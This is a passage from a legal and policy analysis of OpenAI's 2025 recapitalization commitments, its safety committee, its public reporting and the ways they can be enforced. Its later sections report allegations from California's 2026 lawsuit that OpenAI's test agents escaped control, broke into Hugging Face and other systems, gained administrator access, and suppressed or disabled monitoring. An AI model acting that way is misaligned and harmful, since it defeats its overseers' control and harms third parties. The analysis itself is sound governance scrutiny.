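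If he did nothing, the certificate would take effect and the vote would lapse in 2037. Nobody would owe a second notice then, because the nonprofit would not be consenting to anything new. But the nonprofit would still hold the Class N stock, and under paragraph 2 it "will retain control" for as long as it holds that stock. A later attorney general could therefore argue that OpenAI broke the MOU when the vote lapsed.

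OpenAI would answer that it had followed the MOU's procedure for removing the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors. This argument is stronger than the similar one about the SSC, because paragraph 19 names the change that paragraph 2 seems to forbid. The attorney general could reply that the procedure exists to give him time to object. The question is close, and he would be wise to raise it in 2027, while a judge could still stop the amendment and before investors bought shares in reliance on it.

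### Giving up the Class N stock

The nonprofit's board could also give up the stock altogether. This would not require a proposal from the PBC's board or a stockholder vote, so six directors could approve it at a single meeting.

More of the arrangement would end if the nonprofit stopped holding the Class N stock than would end through an expiry date, and by a wide margin. The promise of control in paragraph 2 and the six approval rights in paragraph 7 apply only "so long as" or "as long as" the nonprofit holds that stock, so both would end without any breach. The PBC's board and a majority of its stockholders could then remove the mission from Article III under Delaware's default rules.

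The duty to give notice would lose most of its value as well. The nonprofit must give notice before it consents to a change, so without a right to consent, it could argue that it had nothing to report. Other promises would survive in the MOU, including the annual public report and the SSC's power to halt releases. The nonprofit could still sue the PBC under the SSC's contract, but it could no longer replace PBC directors who ignored the SSC.

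Paragraph 19 does not clearly require OpenAI to give notice before the nonprofit surrenders the stock. Its clause on Class N rights covers only amendments to the certificate, and the nonprofit could give back a share without amending anything. But the nonprofit would be giving up control of the PBC, which fits the ordinary meaning of a "change of control". OpenAI could reply that control changes only when someone else acquires it, and that a scattered group of stockholders had not acquired it. The attorney general's reading is better, because it would be strange to require three weeks' notice before the nonprofit weakened the Class N stock but none before it gave the stock up.

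California's attorney general would have a weak contract claim after receiving the notice, because the MOU leaves this decision to the nonprofit's board. He would have a stronger claim under charity law, which bars directors from simply giving away a valuable charitable asset. OpenAI dropped its first plan to end the nonprofit's control before any court ruled on how that principle applies to it. A surrender would be easier to defend if the nonprofit received a very large payment, or if it transferred the stock to another charity with the same mission.

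Fried and Reiter think OpenAI cannot easily discard the nonprofit's control, because two states still regulate the nonprofit. They are probably right, but the difficulty comes from charity law and the attorneys general's willingness to enforce it. The MOU itself makes it easier for the nonprofit to give up the Class N stock than to change the stock's rights.

### Rewriting the nonprofit's purpose

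The nonprofit could keep the Class N stock but change what it uses its control for. OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) set the nonprofit up as a non-stock corporation, so it has no stockholders to vote on amendments. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of all its directors can amend the certificate.

If six directors changed the purpose from ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity to building AGI and sharing its benefits widely, OpenAI would find it harder to justify standing aside for a safer competitor. Not For Private Gain quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, drawing the same distinction: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

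Paragraph 19 covers changes to the mission in the PBC's certificate but not changes to the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate. Paragraph 3 provides that the nonprofit's mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which OpenAI could read as a statement about closing day only.

But the same paragraph requires the PBC and the nonprofit to have identical missions. If that is a continuing promise, the PBC would have to change its mission to match any change in the nonprofit's, and the nonprofit could not consent to that without giving the attorney general 21 days' notice. That notice might come only after the nonprofit had rewritten its own purpose.

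General charity law fills much of this gap. Property that a charity holds for one purpose usually stays dedicated to it, even if the directors later adopt a different purpose. A court can redirect the property only in limited circumstances, such as when the original purpose has become impossible. The nonprofit's stake in the PBC would therefore probably remain tied to the old mission, and the attorneys general could sue to enforce it, though the missing notice would delay them.

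The risk has some precedent, because OpenAI has changed its descriptions of its mission before. Not For Private Gain cites a Fortune report that the company changed its mission statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. Fried and Reiter also describe the 2019 mission as ensuring that "safe AGI" is developed, and the 2025 version as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the purpose clause that Not For Private Gain quoted from the nonprofit's certificate in April 2025 already had the shorter wording, so the recapitalization does not seem to have changed the clause that legally binds the nonprofit. The group found no public change to the mission in the following year.

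### Looser rules for the safety committee

The attorneys general may get less warning of a change to the SSC than of a change to the Class N stock. Paragraph 11 requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority but sets no minimum period, so OpenAI could argue that one day's notice is enough. Paragraph 20's rules on complete information and paid experts apply to the 21-day notices but do not clearly apply to this one.

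The rule for the contract that gives the SSC its approval right is looser still. OpenAI only has to send the attorney general material amendments "promptly", so it can amend the contract first and send the amendment afterward. If the nonprofit and the PBC removed the committee's approval right entirely, they would break paragraph 9, but smaller changes could weaken that right. For example, if the contract gave the committee 30 days to review a model, the two boards could cut that to three days, possibly without breaching the MOU.

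The nonprofit must give three weeks' notice before consenting to move the PBC's headquarters to Nevada, but perhaps only a day's notice before limiting the SSC's power to stop a dangerous model. Short notice would be useful if the nonprofit needed to expand the SSC's powers at once, as it might after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But the MOU could have allowed quick changes that strengthened the SSC and required longer notice of those that weakened it.

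Not For Private Gain also asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. A company's contracts normally continue when it lists, but agreements that give investors special rights in a private company often end automatically then. Paragraph 13 of the MOU requires the nonprofit's written consent to end the contract under which the PBC supplies it with staff and services, but paragraph 9 includes no such protection for the SSC's contract.

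## What the attorneys general and the public can see

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta said when the deal closed that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". He cannot check this from the 21-day notices, because they cover only changes that OpenAI proposes. To learn how the company behaves between notices, the attorneys general depend mainly on regular meetings, and the public is supposed to get an annual report.

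### Six meetings a year

Paragraph 18 of the MOU with California Attorney General Bonta gives his office two meetings a year with members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee. Senior PBC staff must be available every quarter, and more often if needed. Before each meeting, OpenAI helps set the agenda and supplies "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". Delaware's Statement has a matching paragraph.

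OpenAI only has to make these people available, so Bonta has to ask for the meetings. The paragraph doesn't list documents that OpenAI must bring. An incomplete 21-day notice counts as never filed, but an incomplete briefing has no such consequence. Bonta could still argue that OpenAI broke the promise if it hid a serious incident during a briefing, since "operations" is a broad word.

The choice of committee is odd, because an attorney general worried about safety would most want to hear from the SSC, and its chair, Zico Kolter, doesn't have to attend. Only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors aren't on the PBC's board, so if the Mission and Strategy Committee has more than four members, most of them must also be PBC directors. In that case, Bonta would hear about the company from its managers at one meeting and mostly from its directors at another.

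Senior people can also report only what they know. OpenAI claims that it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that California Attorney General Bonta's office filed in November 2026. If so, OpenAI could not have warned him of the attack at any earlier meeting. A meeting in June might have covered the agents that an internal team saw communicating in May, but only if that team had told the staff who attended. The MOU does not require OpenAI to report incidents between meetings.

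Bonta can demand documents under his general powers, though OpenAI can contest a subpoena in court. The MOU has no confidentiality clause, so he could also publish at least the dates and subjects of the meetings. Neither attorney general appears to have done so, and outsiders cannot tell whether all the meetings took place.

### The annual report

Under paragraph 17, the PBC must publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Delaware's default rule requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its stockholders.

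But the default rule is stricter about content. The statement to stockholders must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results. Paragraph 17 requires only that OpenAI demonstrate progress. OpenAI could probably satisfy it with a report about ChatGPT's users and AI's contributions to medicine that never mentioned the SSC.

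As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the PBC's first annual report on how the nonprofit oversees it. Not For Private Gain found no report in September. At the start of October, the OpenAI Foundation featured posts on health data, weather and crop forecasting for farmers, and its newest director, but no report from the PBC.

Whether the report is late depends on what "annually" means. If OpenAI had to publish within a year of the recapitalization, it missed the deadline by more than five weeks. OpenAI could argue that an annual report normally covers a completed year and comes out some months later. The MOU gives this argument some support, because paragraph 14 sets a deadline of "one year" for the second nonprofit-only director and paragraph 17 sets none. It is too early to call this a breach, but the argument will be hard to sustain if OpenAI still hasn't published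 a report by the spring of 2027.

OpenAI might also argue that it has already reported through its many blog posts, including its long account of the Hugging Face incident, since paragraph 17 doesn't prescribe a format. But explaining one security failure hardly demonstrates progress toward the mission, and the posts about the nonprofit's grants come from the nonprofit, not the PBC.

Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the first report to cover, most of them about whether the nonprofit uses its powers. The topics included how the SSC learned of safety incidents, when directors' duties to the two boards had conflicted, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. Another was the SSC's staff and funding, with figures that readers could compare from year to year. The list also included how OpenAI had prepared to keep the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project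 and assist it.

Paragraph 17 does not require OpenAI to answer any of these questions. OpenAI's lawyers also have a reason to keep the report general, because the state can use a company's public assurances against it. In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

### Documents that remain unpublished

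Several commitments depend on documents OpenAI has not released. The right-hand column lists only what the MOU provides and excludes anything Bonta obtained during his review or could subpoena.

| Unpublished document | What it would help settle | Bonta's right to a copy under the MOU |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution of September 2024 | How far the SSC's authority extends | None stated, though the MOU quotes it |
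| SSC's contract with the PBC | Which actions need the committee's approval | Prompt copy, including material amendments |
| Support and Services Agreement | What staff and technology the nonprofit can demand | None stated |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | When directors must stay out of a decision | None stated |
| Standard for directors' independence | Why the board treats OpenAI's business partners as independent | None stated |

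The Support and Services Agreement implements the PBC's duty to supply the nonprofit. Under paragraph 13 of the MOU, the nonprofit can ask for PBC employees, AI models and related tools, and access to the company's advanced research and intellectual property. The two sides must design any access to research and intellectual property so that it preserves the property's value.

If the nonprofit can obtain unreleased models, its own experts could test them and compare the results with what the PBC tells the SSC, which could greatly strengthen oversight. But the PBC might argue that letting outsiders examine a valuable model puts its intellectual property at risk. The nonprofit's board has the final word on what the nonprofit needs. It is less clear who decides whether an access arrangement protects the intellectual property well enough, though the agreement may specify this.

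A stock market listing would probably force OpenAI to publish some of these documents. Federal securities rules require a company going public to name its independent directors and disclose its larger dealings with directors and executives. They also generally require it to file significant contracts it has with major stockholders. OpenAI might therefore have to publish the Support and Services Agreement and the SSC's contract, perhaps with parts blacked out, though the attorneys general did not get either document released.

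### The September 2026 audit

The fullest public check on the commitments is the audit that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026. Its authors were Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI, both advocacy groups. The audit followed up on a November 2025 assessment by Not For Private Gain, which set out five indicators to watch over the next year.

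The authors worked from public sources, comparing the two agreements with OpenAI's announcements, its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, press coverage and transcripts from Musk's lawsuit. They rated 20 of the 21 commitments, leaving out the attorney general's right to have the nonprofit pay for experts.

| Rating | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; control through Class N stock; shared mission; publication of the Charter; SSC's power to halt releases |
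| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets in California; nonprofit's approval of six PBC actions; SSC's oversight and approval right; SSC chair's role; meetings with the attorneys general; 21-day notices; directors' training |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; staff and services for the nonprofit; majority of independent directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Protection of teens and others |
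| Uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and PBC committees |
| Not yet due | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director; annual public report |

These ratings don't establish that OpenAI kept 13 of the 20 promises, because "presumed compliant" mostly means that nothing public contradicts compliance. The authors gave this rating to the meetings with the attorneys general while noting that nothing about their frequency or content is public. They also gave it to the SSC's contract, although OpenAI had not revealed whether the committee still had its approval right.

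Such a presumption is stronger when a breach would have become visible. The PBC has to file any amendment to its certificate with Delaware, where anyone can obtain it, so the absence of an amendment is decent evidence that OpenAI did not owe a 21-day notice for one. A missed training session would leave no public trace, so the lack of public information about the training is very weak evidence of compliance. The paper was also not quite consistent. It called OpenAI's compliance on the PBC's three committees "uncertain" because nobody had confirmed that the committees existed, yet it had no better evidence that the training had taken place.

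OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the federal government a 5% equity stake, but it has not said whether its own contribution would be new shares or existing ones, possibly including the nonprofit's. New shares would dilute every stockholder, whereas using the nonprofit's shares would make the charity alone pay for something that benefited the whole company. The authors presumed that the nonprofit's charitable assets were safe but asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not use them for the government's stake.

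The authors had opposed the restructuring and still called it "a major loss for the public", so there is reason for caution about their three "potentially noncompliant" ratings. Those ratings reflect worries about how OpenAI uses its discretion more than proof that it broke a term. The authors' opposition also makes their favorable ratings more credible, at least for the five commitments where they had positive evidence.

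Four of those five concern things anyone can look up, such as the headquarters address and the Charter's text. The fifth rests on Kolter's testimony about the SSC's requests for delay. He testified because Musk had sued OpenAI, and without that lawsuit the public might not know that the committee had ever delayed a model.

OpenAI has since appointed Paul Christiano, meeting one of the two commitments that were not yet due. That would raise the number of "compliant" ratings to six and leave the annual report outstanding. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company put online after the deal's first anniversary, accepted that the appointment met the requirement, "but just barely".

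Paragraph 13 of the MOU does not oblige the nonprofit to ask the PBC for staff, so the same critics overstated it when they wrote that the MOU requires the nonprofit to staff the SSC properly. The lack of such an obligation is a serious gap in the commitments, and describing it as a neglected duty obscures it.

### What came out by other routes

Musk's lawsuit also revealed more about conflicts of interest than OpenAI's disclosures had. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from the case showed that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the MOU. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo, who also sits on the SSC, all held shares in Cerebras.

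The contract may have been good for OpenAI, which needs an enormous number of chips. Paragraph 16 does not forbid such deals as long as the company has "robust" conflict policies. But without seeing the policy, outsiders cannot tell whether D'Angelo should have stayed out of the decision, or whether he did.

US charities must also make their annual tax returns public. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's first return since the recapitalization, which the Times obtained. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in PBC equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Those rights are probably the warrant, whose size OpenAI had not disclosed. If so, the return gives a dollar value for part of what the nonprofit received when it gave up the profits above the caps.

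The return also shows that the nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. In March 2026, the nonprofit announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The public can therefore follow the nonprofit's grants fairly well. But it has no comparable information about the nonprofit's supervision of the PBC, which Not For Private Gain describes as the nonprofit's most important and least visible function.

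### What an independent monitor would add

Neither agreement with OpenAI provides for an independent monitor, an outside person or firm that checks and reports to the regulator on whether a company is keeping its promises, usually at the company's expense. Regulators have used monitors in hospital conversions.

A monitor with access to OpenAI's records could have confirmed or refuted most of the eight presumptions in a few days, using little more than a signed copy of the SSC's contract, the training attendance list and the meeting dates. The mission-only rule would have been harder to check, because a monitor who read the PBC board's minutes and interviewed its directors might still be unable to tell whether investors' returns had influenced a decision.

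Bonta's right to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense comes closest to this. But it applies only to transactions that require 21 days' notice, so it does not cover hiring an expert to examine how OpenAI's models escaped from a test.

Kolter can attend every PBC board meeting and knows far more about AI than most lawyers or accountants would, so OpenAI could reasonably say it already has a monitor. But the MOU does not require him to report to the attorneys general, and because he is responsible for some of the commitments, he would be judging his own committee's work. An outside monitor would have drawbacks too, since OpenAI would have to share security secrets with one more outsider, and someone who is good at checking committee lists may be poor at judging whether a test environment is secure.

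The four outside organizations that began assessing OpenAI's models in November 2026 have the technical skill for that second job. OpenAI's published protocols for them cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. These resemble a monitor's working rules, but OpenAI set up the program and chose the assessors. The assessments are meant to cover the models and their safeguards, but not questions such as whether the PBC's directors are independent. Paragraph 18 lets Bonta's office help set the agenda for the quarterly meetings, so he could still ask OpenAI to have the assessors present their findings there.

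## How the conditions can be enforced, and what California did in 2026

Most people who might notice OpenAI breaking a commitment could not sue over it. Stockholders and the nonprofit can enforce some of the internal terms, but only an attorney general can enforce the conditions held by regulators. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, relying on laws that apply to any business.

### Stockholders and the nonprofit

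Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of a PBC can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock, a threshold only Microsoft, the nonprofit and a few other large investors could meet.

A stock market listing would lower the threshold to 2% of the company's stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the same valuation, a plaintiff would need less than one eight-thousandth as much stock as before. Pension funds could easily qualify, and so could many OpenAI employees.

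But most stockholders own shares to make money, so they are more likely to complain that the directors cared too much about the public benefit than too little. Any who sued would also have to overcome the statute's protection for informed and disinterested decisions.

The mission-only rule may be easier to enforce. Section 367 covers suits over the balancing requirement, which the rule replaces on safety and security issues. A stockholder with a single share could therefore argue that the 2% threshold does not apply to a suit over the rule, though no court appears to have decided this. An employee who believed the PBC's board had released a dangerous model to please investors would be a plausible plaintiff, but would need evidence of the directors' reasons. The employee would normally also have to convince a judge that the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue its own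 directors.

Within OpenAI, the nonprofit has the best legal position to enforce the conditions. It can sue as a large stockholder, as the holder of the Class N stock, or under the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. But its board would have to authorize the suit, and nine of its eleven directors are also directors of the company it would be suing.

Kolter and Christiano probably could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf as individual directors. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director of a stock corporation sue for the company merely because he was a director, partly because stockholders could already bring such suits. Kolter or Christiano could ask for an exception because a charity has no stockholders, but a judge might answer that the attorney general already fills that role. They would do better to take their evidence to one of the two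 attorneys general.

### California's contract claim

Paragraph 24 of the MOU with the California Attorney General sends disputes "arising under this MOU" to the San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofit consented to that court's jurisdiction, so it cannot argue that only Delaware courts may hear such a dispute because it is a Delaware charity. But the MOU does not specify a governing law, and in May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers had kept open the option of disputing which state's law applied. A judge would probably apply California law to the contract and Delaware law to the directors' duties.

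Bonta also kept his other powers. Paragraph 23 of the MOU does not affect either side's rights in any other litigation, and in paragraph 28 he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". OpenAI therefore cannot use his non-objection as a defense against a suit over how it tests its models. Obsolete reported that both attorneys general made their non-objections depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and reserved the right to go to court over a dispute.

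Members of the public cannot bring the contract claim. Courts rarely let people sue over a government contract just because they benefit from it, and paragraph 23 limits the MOU's terms to the parties.

### What a court could order

The MOU names a court but does not list what an attorney general could ask that court to order. The table separates the remedies written in the MOU from those that would have to come from general law.

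| Remedy | In the MOU? | Where it would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement for reviewing a transaction | Yes, paragraph 20 | The MOU itself |
| Withdrawal of the non-objection | Partly; paragraph 22 sets conditions but no procedure | The MOU and contract law |
| Order to keep a promise | No | Contract law |
| Damages | No | Contract law, but the state's loss would be hard to measure |
| Removal of nonprofit directors | No | Charity law |
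| Undoing the recapitalization, or compensation for the nonprofit | No | Charity law |
| Fine for breaking the MOU | No | None |

The most realistic contract remedy is a court order to keep the promise. Courts prefer to award money, but they order performance when money cannot repair a breach, and California would lose no measurable sum if, say, the second nonprofit-only seat fell vacant. The promise must also be specific enough for a judge to know exactly what to order. A judge could order the nonprofit to fill the seat, but could hardly enforce an order to "continue to undertake measures" to protect teenagers.

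Even a clear promise carries no penalty for breaking it. Suppose the PBC has still not published its annual report in the spring of 2027, and the attorney general sues the nonprofit. If the PBC publishes the report a week later, the case is over, and OpenAI has lost nothing by waiting to be sued except some legal fees and a few bad headlines.

Reopening the non-objection would be a much bigger step. If Bonta learned that OpenAI had left out material facts, he could argue that his promise not to object no longer bound him and that OpenAI's promises remained in force, because neither side can end the MOU alone. He would want to avoid asking a court to cancel the whole agreement for misrepresentation, because that would release OpenAI from its promises too.

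Such a claim might arise from the Cerebras contract. If OpenAI was already negotiating it in October 2025 and did not tell Bonta that its leaders held shares in Cerebras, he could argue that this was a material fact. Nobody has shown that this happened, and OpenAI could reply that one supplier contract had little bearing on the recapitalization.

It is also unclear what an objection could achieve now. The deal has closed, and investors have since agreed to put in more than $100 billion. A judge would be very reluctant to take their shares away. The judge could more plausibly give the nonprofit additional shares or strengthen its control, but the MOU provides for neither.

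Another condition in paragraph 22 is that no "material change" occurs in OpenAI's business that would make its information outdated. The condition has no end date, so read literally, it would let Bonta object whenever OpenAI's business changed substantially, which happens every few months. A court would almost certainly read it as covering only the period before closing.

Removing directors would require a case under charity law against the nonprofit's board. The attorney general would have to prove serious misconduct, since a bad decision made in good faith is not normally enough. Removal could also affect the PBC, because whoever replaced those directors would control the Class N stock and could then replace the PBC's board.

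### Delaware and the Court of Chancery

Delaware's attorney general would normally bring her case in the Court of Chancery, where judges decide corporate disputes without juries. Without a promise signed by OpenAI, she would first base her case on the nonprofit directors' duty to the charity.

The nonprofit directors' duty to the mission may be more useful than a contract because it applies to decisions that neither agreement anticipated, such as how the nonprofit votes its shares in a merger. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete, thought this duty partly made up for the overlap between the boards because the attorneys general could go on enforcing it.

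In Chancery, an attorney general could ask the court to block a transaction or order money repaid to the charity. The court could also decide whether an amendment to the PBC's certificate was valid, and its reading of Delaware directors' duties would carry more weight than a California judge's. The Statement of No Objection would serve as evidence in such a case. Directors who accepted its terms in 2025 could not easily claim that they did not know what the attorney general thought their duty required.

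Delaware law also lets the attorney general ask Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. This threat is not very credible here, because revoking the nonprofit's charter would destroy the body that the Delaware Department of Justice had spent a year trying to keep in control of the PBC. Jennings does not appear to have brought any case over the commitments in their first year.

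### The price of breaking a safety framework

The MOU does not include a fine, but a California statute does. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect.

A million-dollar penalty is trivial to a company worth hundreds of billions. But the attorney general does not have to show that anyone suffered a loss, and OpenAI cannot avoid the penalty by complying after he sues.

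SB 53 penalizes OpenAI for breaking its own framework, but OpenAI can change the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI needs the attorney general's agreement to change its promises in the MOU, but the MOU sets no penalty for breaking them. If OpenAI wrote the SSC's halting power into the framework, that power would have both protections for as long as OpenAI left it there.

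After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, supporting additions to SB 53 such as shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which was written by critics. The report card pointed out that OpenAI's own reforms remained voluntary. If the legislature adopted the proposals, they would bind OpenAI whatever its boards later decided.

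### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in early September 2026. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, quotes him saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that did not include charity law.

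He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. The complaint names the nonprofit, the PBC and "DOES 1-100", placeholders that let the state add people or companies as defendants later. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

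In its complaint, the California Attorney General's office alleges two main kinds of wrongdoing, one of which is dangerous testing. It alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" from experimental models the protections it puts into public ones, and that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state describes the attack as one of several. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into informational websites, databases of widely used code and foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

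The other kind is deception. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also uses OpenAI's later disclosures against it in the complaint. In October the company said that agents it had deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

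The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap looks bad but does not by itself prove deception, because OpenAI may have told investigators about minor incidents that fell below its threshold for public disclosure. A list of the incidents would show whether it did, but the state says OpenAI has refused to give detailed information about all of them.

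Bonta was plainly unhappy with what the subpoenas produced. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state received "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get information, because it can now demand documents and question witnesses under oath. It could ask SSC members, for example, what OpenAI had told them before the attack.

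OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. He has a point about the wider industry, since in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. But similar accidents at other labs are no defense if OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. Pusateri's claim of cooperation contradicts the complaint, and a judge can test it by looking at what OpenAI handed over.

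### What the state is asking for

The state bases its case on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Using a road is one such right, and the state argues that using computer systems connected to the internet is another.

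The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, the two defendants would together owe $400,000 if the judge counted each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if the judge counted each of a million Californians who read a misleading assurance. Judges can also set a lower amount per violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, where the trial judge had counted individual communications.

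The court orders could matter more than the money. If a judge required OpenAI to monitor all of its internal tests, the court could hold the company in contempt for failing to do so. In 2025, Bonta accepted the MOU instead of seeking a court order, but he could now get one through a judgment or a settlement.

OpenAI would probably ask for something in return for a settlement, such as a release from every claim connected with the attack. If the release covered claims under the MOU, California would give up part of the 2025 agreement. Otherwise, it would have both a court order and the MOU.

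### Why the suit is not about the MOU

The caption of the complaint cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, but not breach of contract or California's charity-supervision act. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the MOU. The omission deserves some explanation because this was the first major dispute between California and OpenAI after the recapitalization.

The MOU was poorly suited to responding to the attack. Nothing public shows that the PBC's board broke the mission-only rule, and paragraph 11 lets the SSC require safeguards without obliging it to. Bonta might have a decent claim under paragraph 18 if, at its quarterly meetings, OpenAI had concealed dozens of losses of control. But that claim would only get him an order to provide information, which he can now seek through the lawsuit.

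The laws he chose also apply directly to the PBC, which ran the tests and earns the revenue but never signed the MOU. They allow penalties, and the state doesn't first have to argue over whether a "representation" is an enforceable promise.

How Bonta's office divides its work may have played a part. Nicklas Akers is the senior lawyer on the complaint, while Elizabeth Kim signed the MOU for the office. A team that usually brings consumer cases would naturally use consumer law.

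Other states had already used similar laws without any special agreement. The Florida Attorney General sued over ChatGPT in June 2026 under a deceptive-practices statute and public nuisance law, and also sought to hold Altman personally liable. Boone reported that at least eight states were suing over the chatbot by November. Fifteen states pressed the company for answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta did not need California's MOU to sue, though it may have given him better access to the company.

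The caption omits SB 53 as well as the MOU, even though the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies and SB 53 has fines for breaking a published framework. Lawyers choose the claims they can prove most easily and leave others for later, so the omission of the MOU doesn't mean Bonta thinks it is unenforceable. California generally allows four years to sue over a written contract, so he or a successor could bring a claim over the events of July 2026 until the summer of 2030.

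The attorney general could also add charity claims to the existing case. The charity-supervision act lists the Unfair Competition Law among the laws he can use to enforce a charitable trust, and the nonprofit is already a defendant. The PBC ran the tests, so the state may have named the nonprofit as well simply to avoid an argument over who was responsible. If the state pursues the nonprofit for failing to supervise the PBC, the suit will come much closer to testing the 2025 arrangement.

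When OpenAI's conduct alarmed California's attorney general, he had a more convenient tool than the MOU. He has not yet tested the MOU in a dispute it was written for, such as an attempt to end the nonprofit's control.

### Musk's lawsuit

Private parties had already tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable obligations. Musk sued in 2024 and also asked Bonta for relator status, which would have let him sue in California's name. Bonta refused, as OpenAI told the federal court in April 2025 in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

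Both attorneys general tried to keep their oversight of OpenAI separate from Musk's lawsuit. Jennings revealed in a friend-of-the-court brief that she was investigating OpenAI's plans, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). After Musk named Bonta in an amended complaint, Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, as MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported. He cited the constitutional rule that generally shields states from suits in federal court.

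When the two offices let the recapitalization proceed, Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). Toberoff was right on the law, because an attorney general's decision not to object is not a ruling, and the MOU's terms leave other litigation unaffected. "Hastily" was less fair, since the negotiations had gone on for months.

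The trial in the spring of 2026 left the recapitalization in place. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June, and the nonprofit still controlled the same PBC when California sued both in November.

The trial helped enforcement mainly by giving other enforcers information. Besides Kolter's testimony and the Cerebras shareholdings, it revealed that Altman held stakes worth a total of more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the largest was about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company with which OpenAI was discussing power purchases. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's dealings before a listing. A private plaintiff with enough money can therefore force disclosures that the MOU does not require, although few charities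 have a former donor as rich and angry as Musk.

### The call to reopen the deal

In May 2026, with the trial under way, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the MOU. The Economic Security Project, whose California branch belongs to the coalition, announced two requests, one of which concerned the planned public offering. The other was for Bonta to evaluate whether the nonprofit's governance and its record of keeping the MOU's commitments were enough to prevent conflicts and provide independent oversight of its assets.

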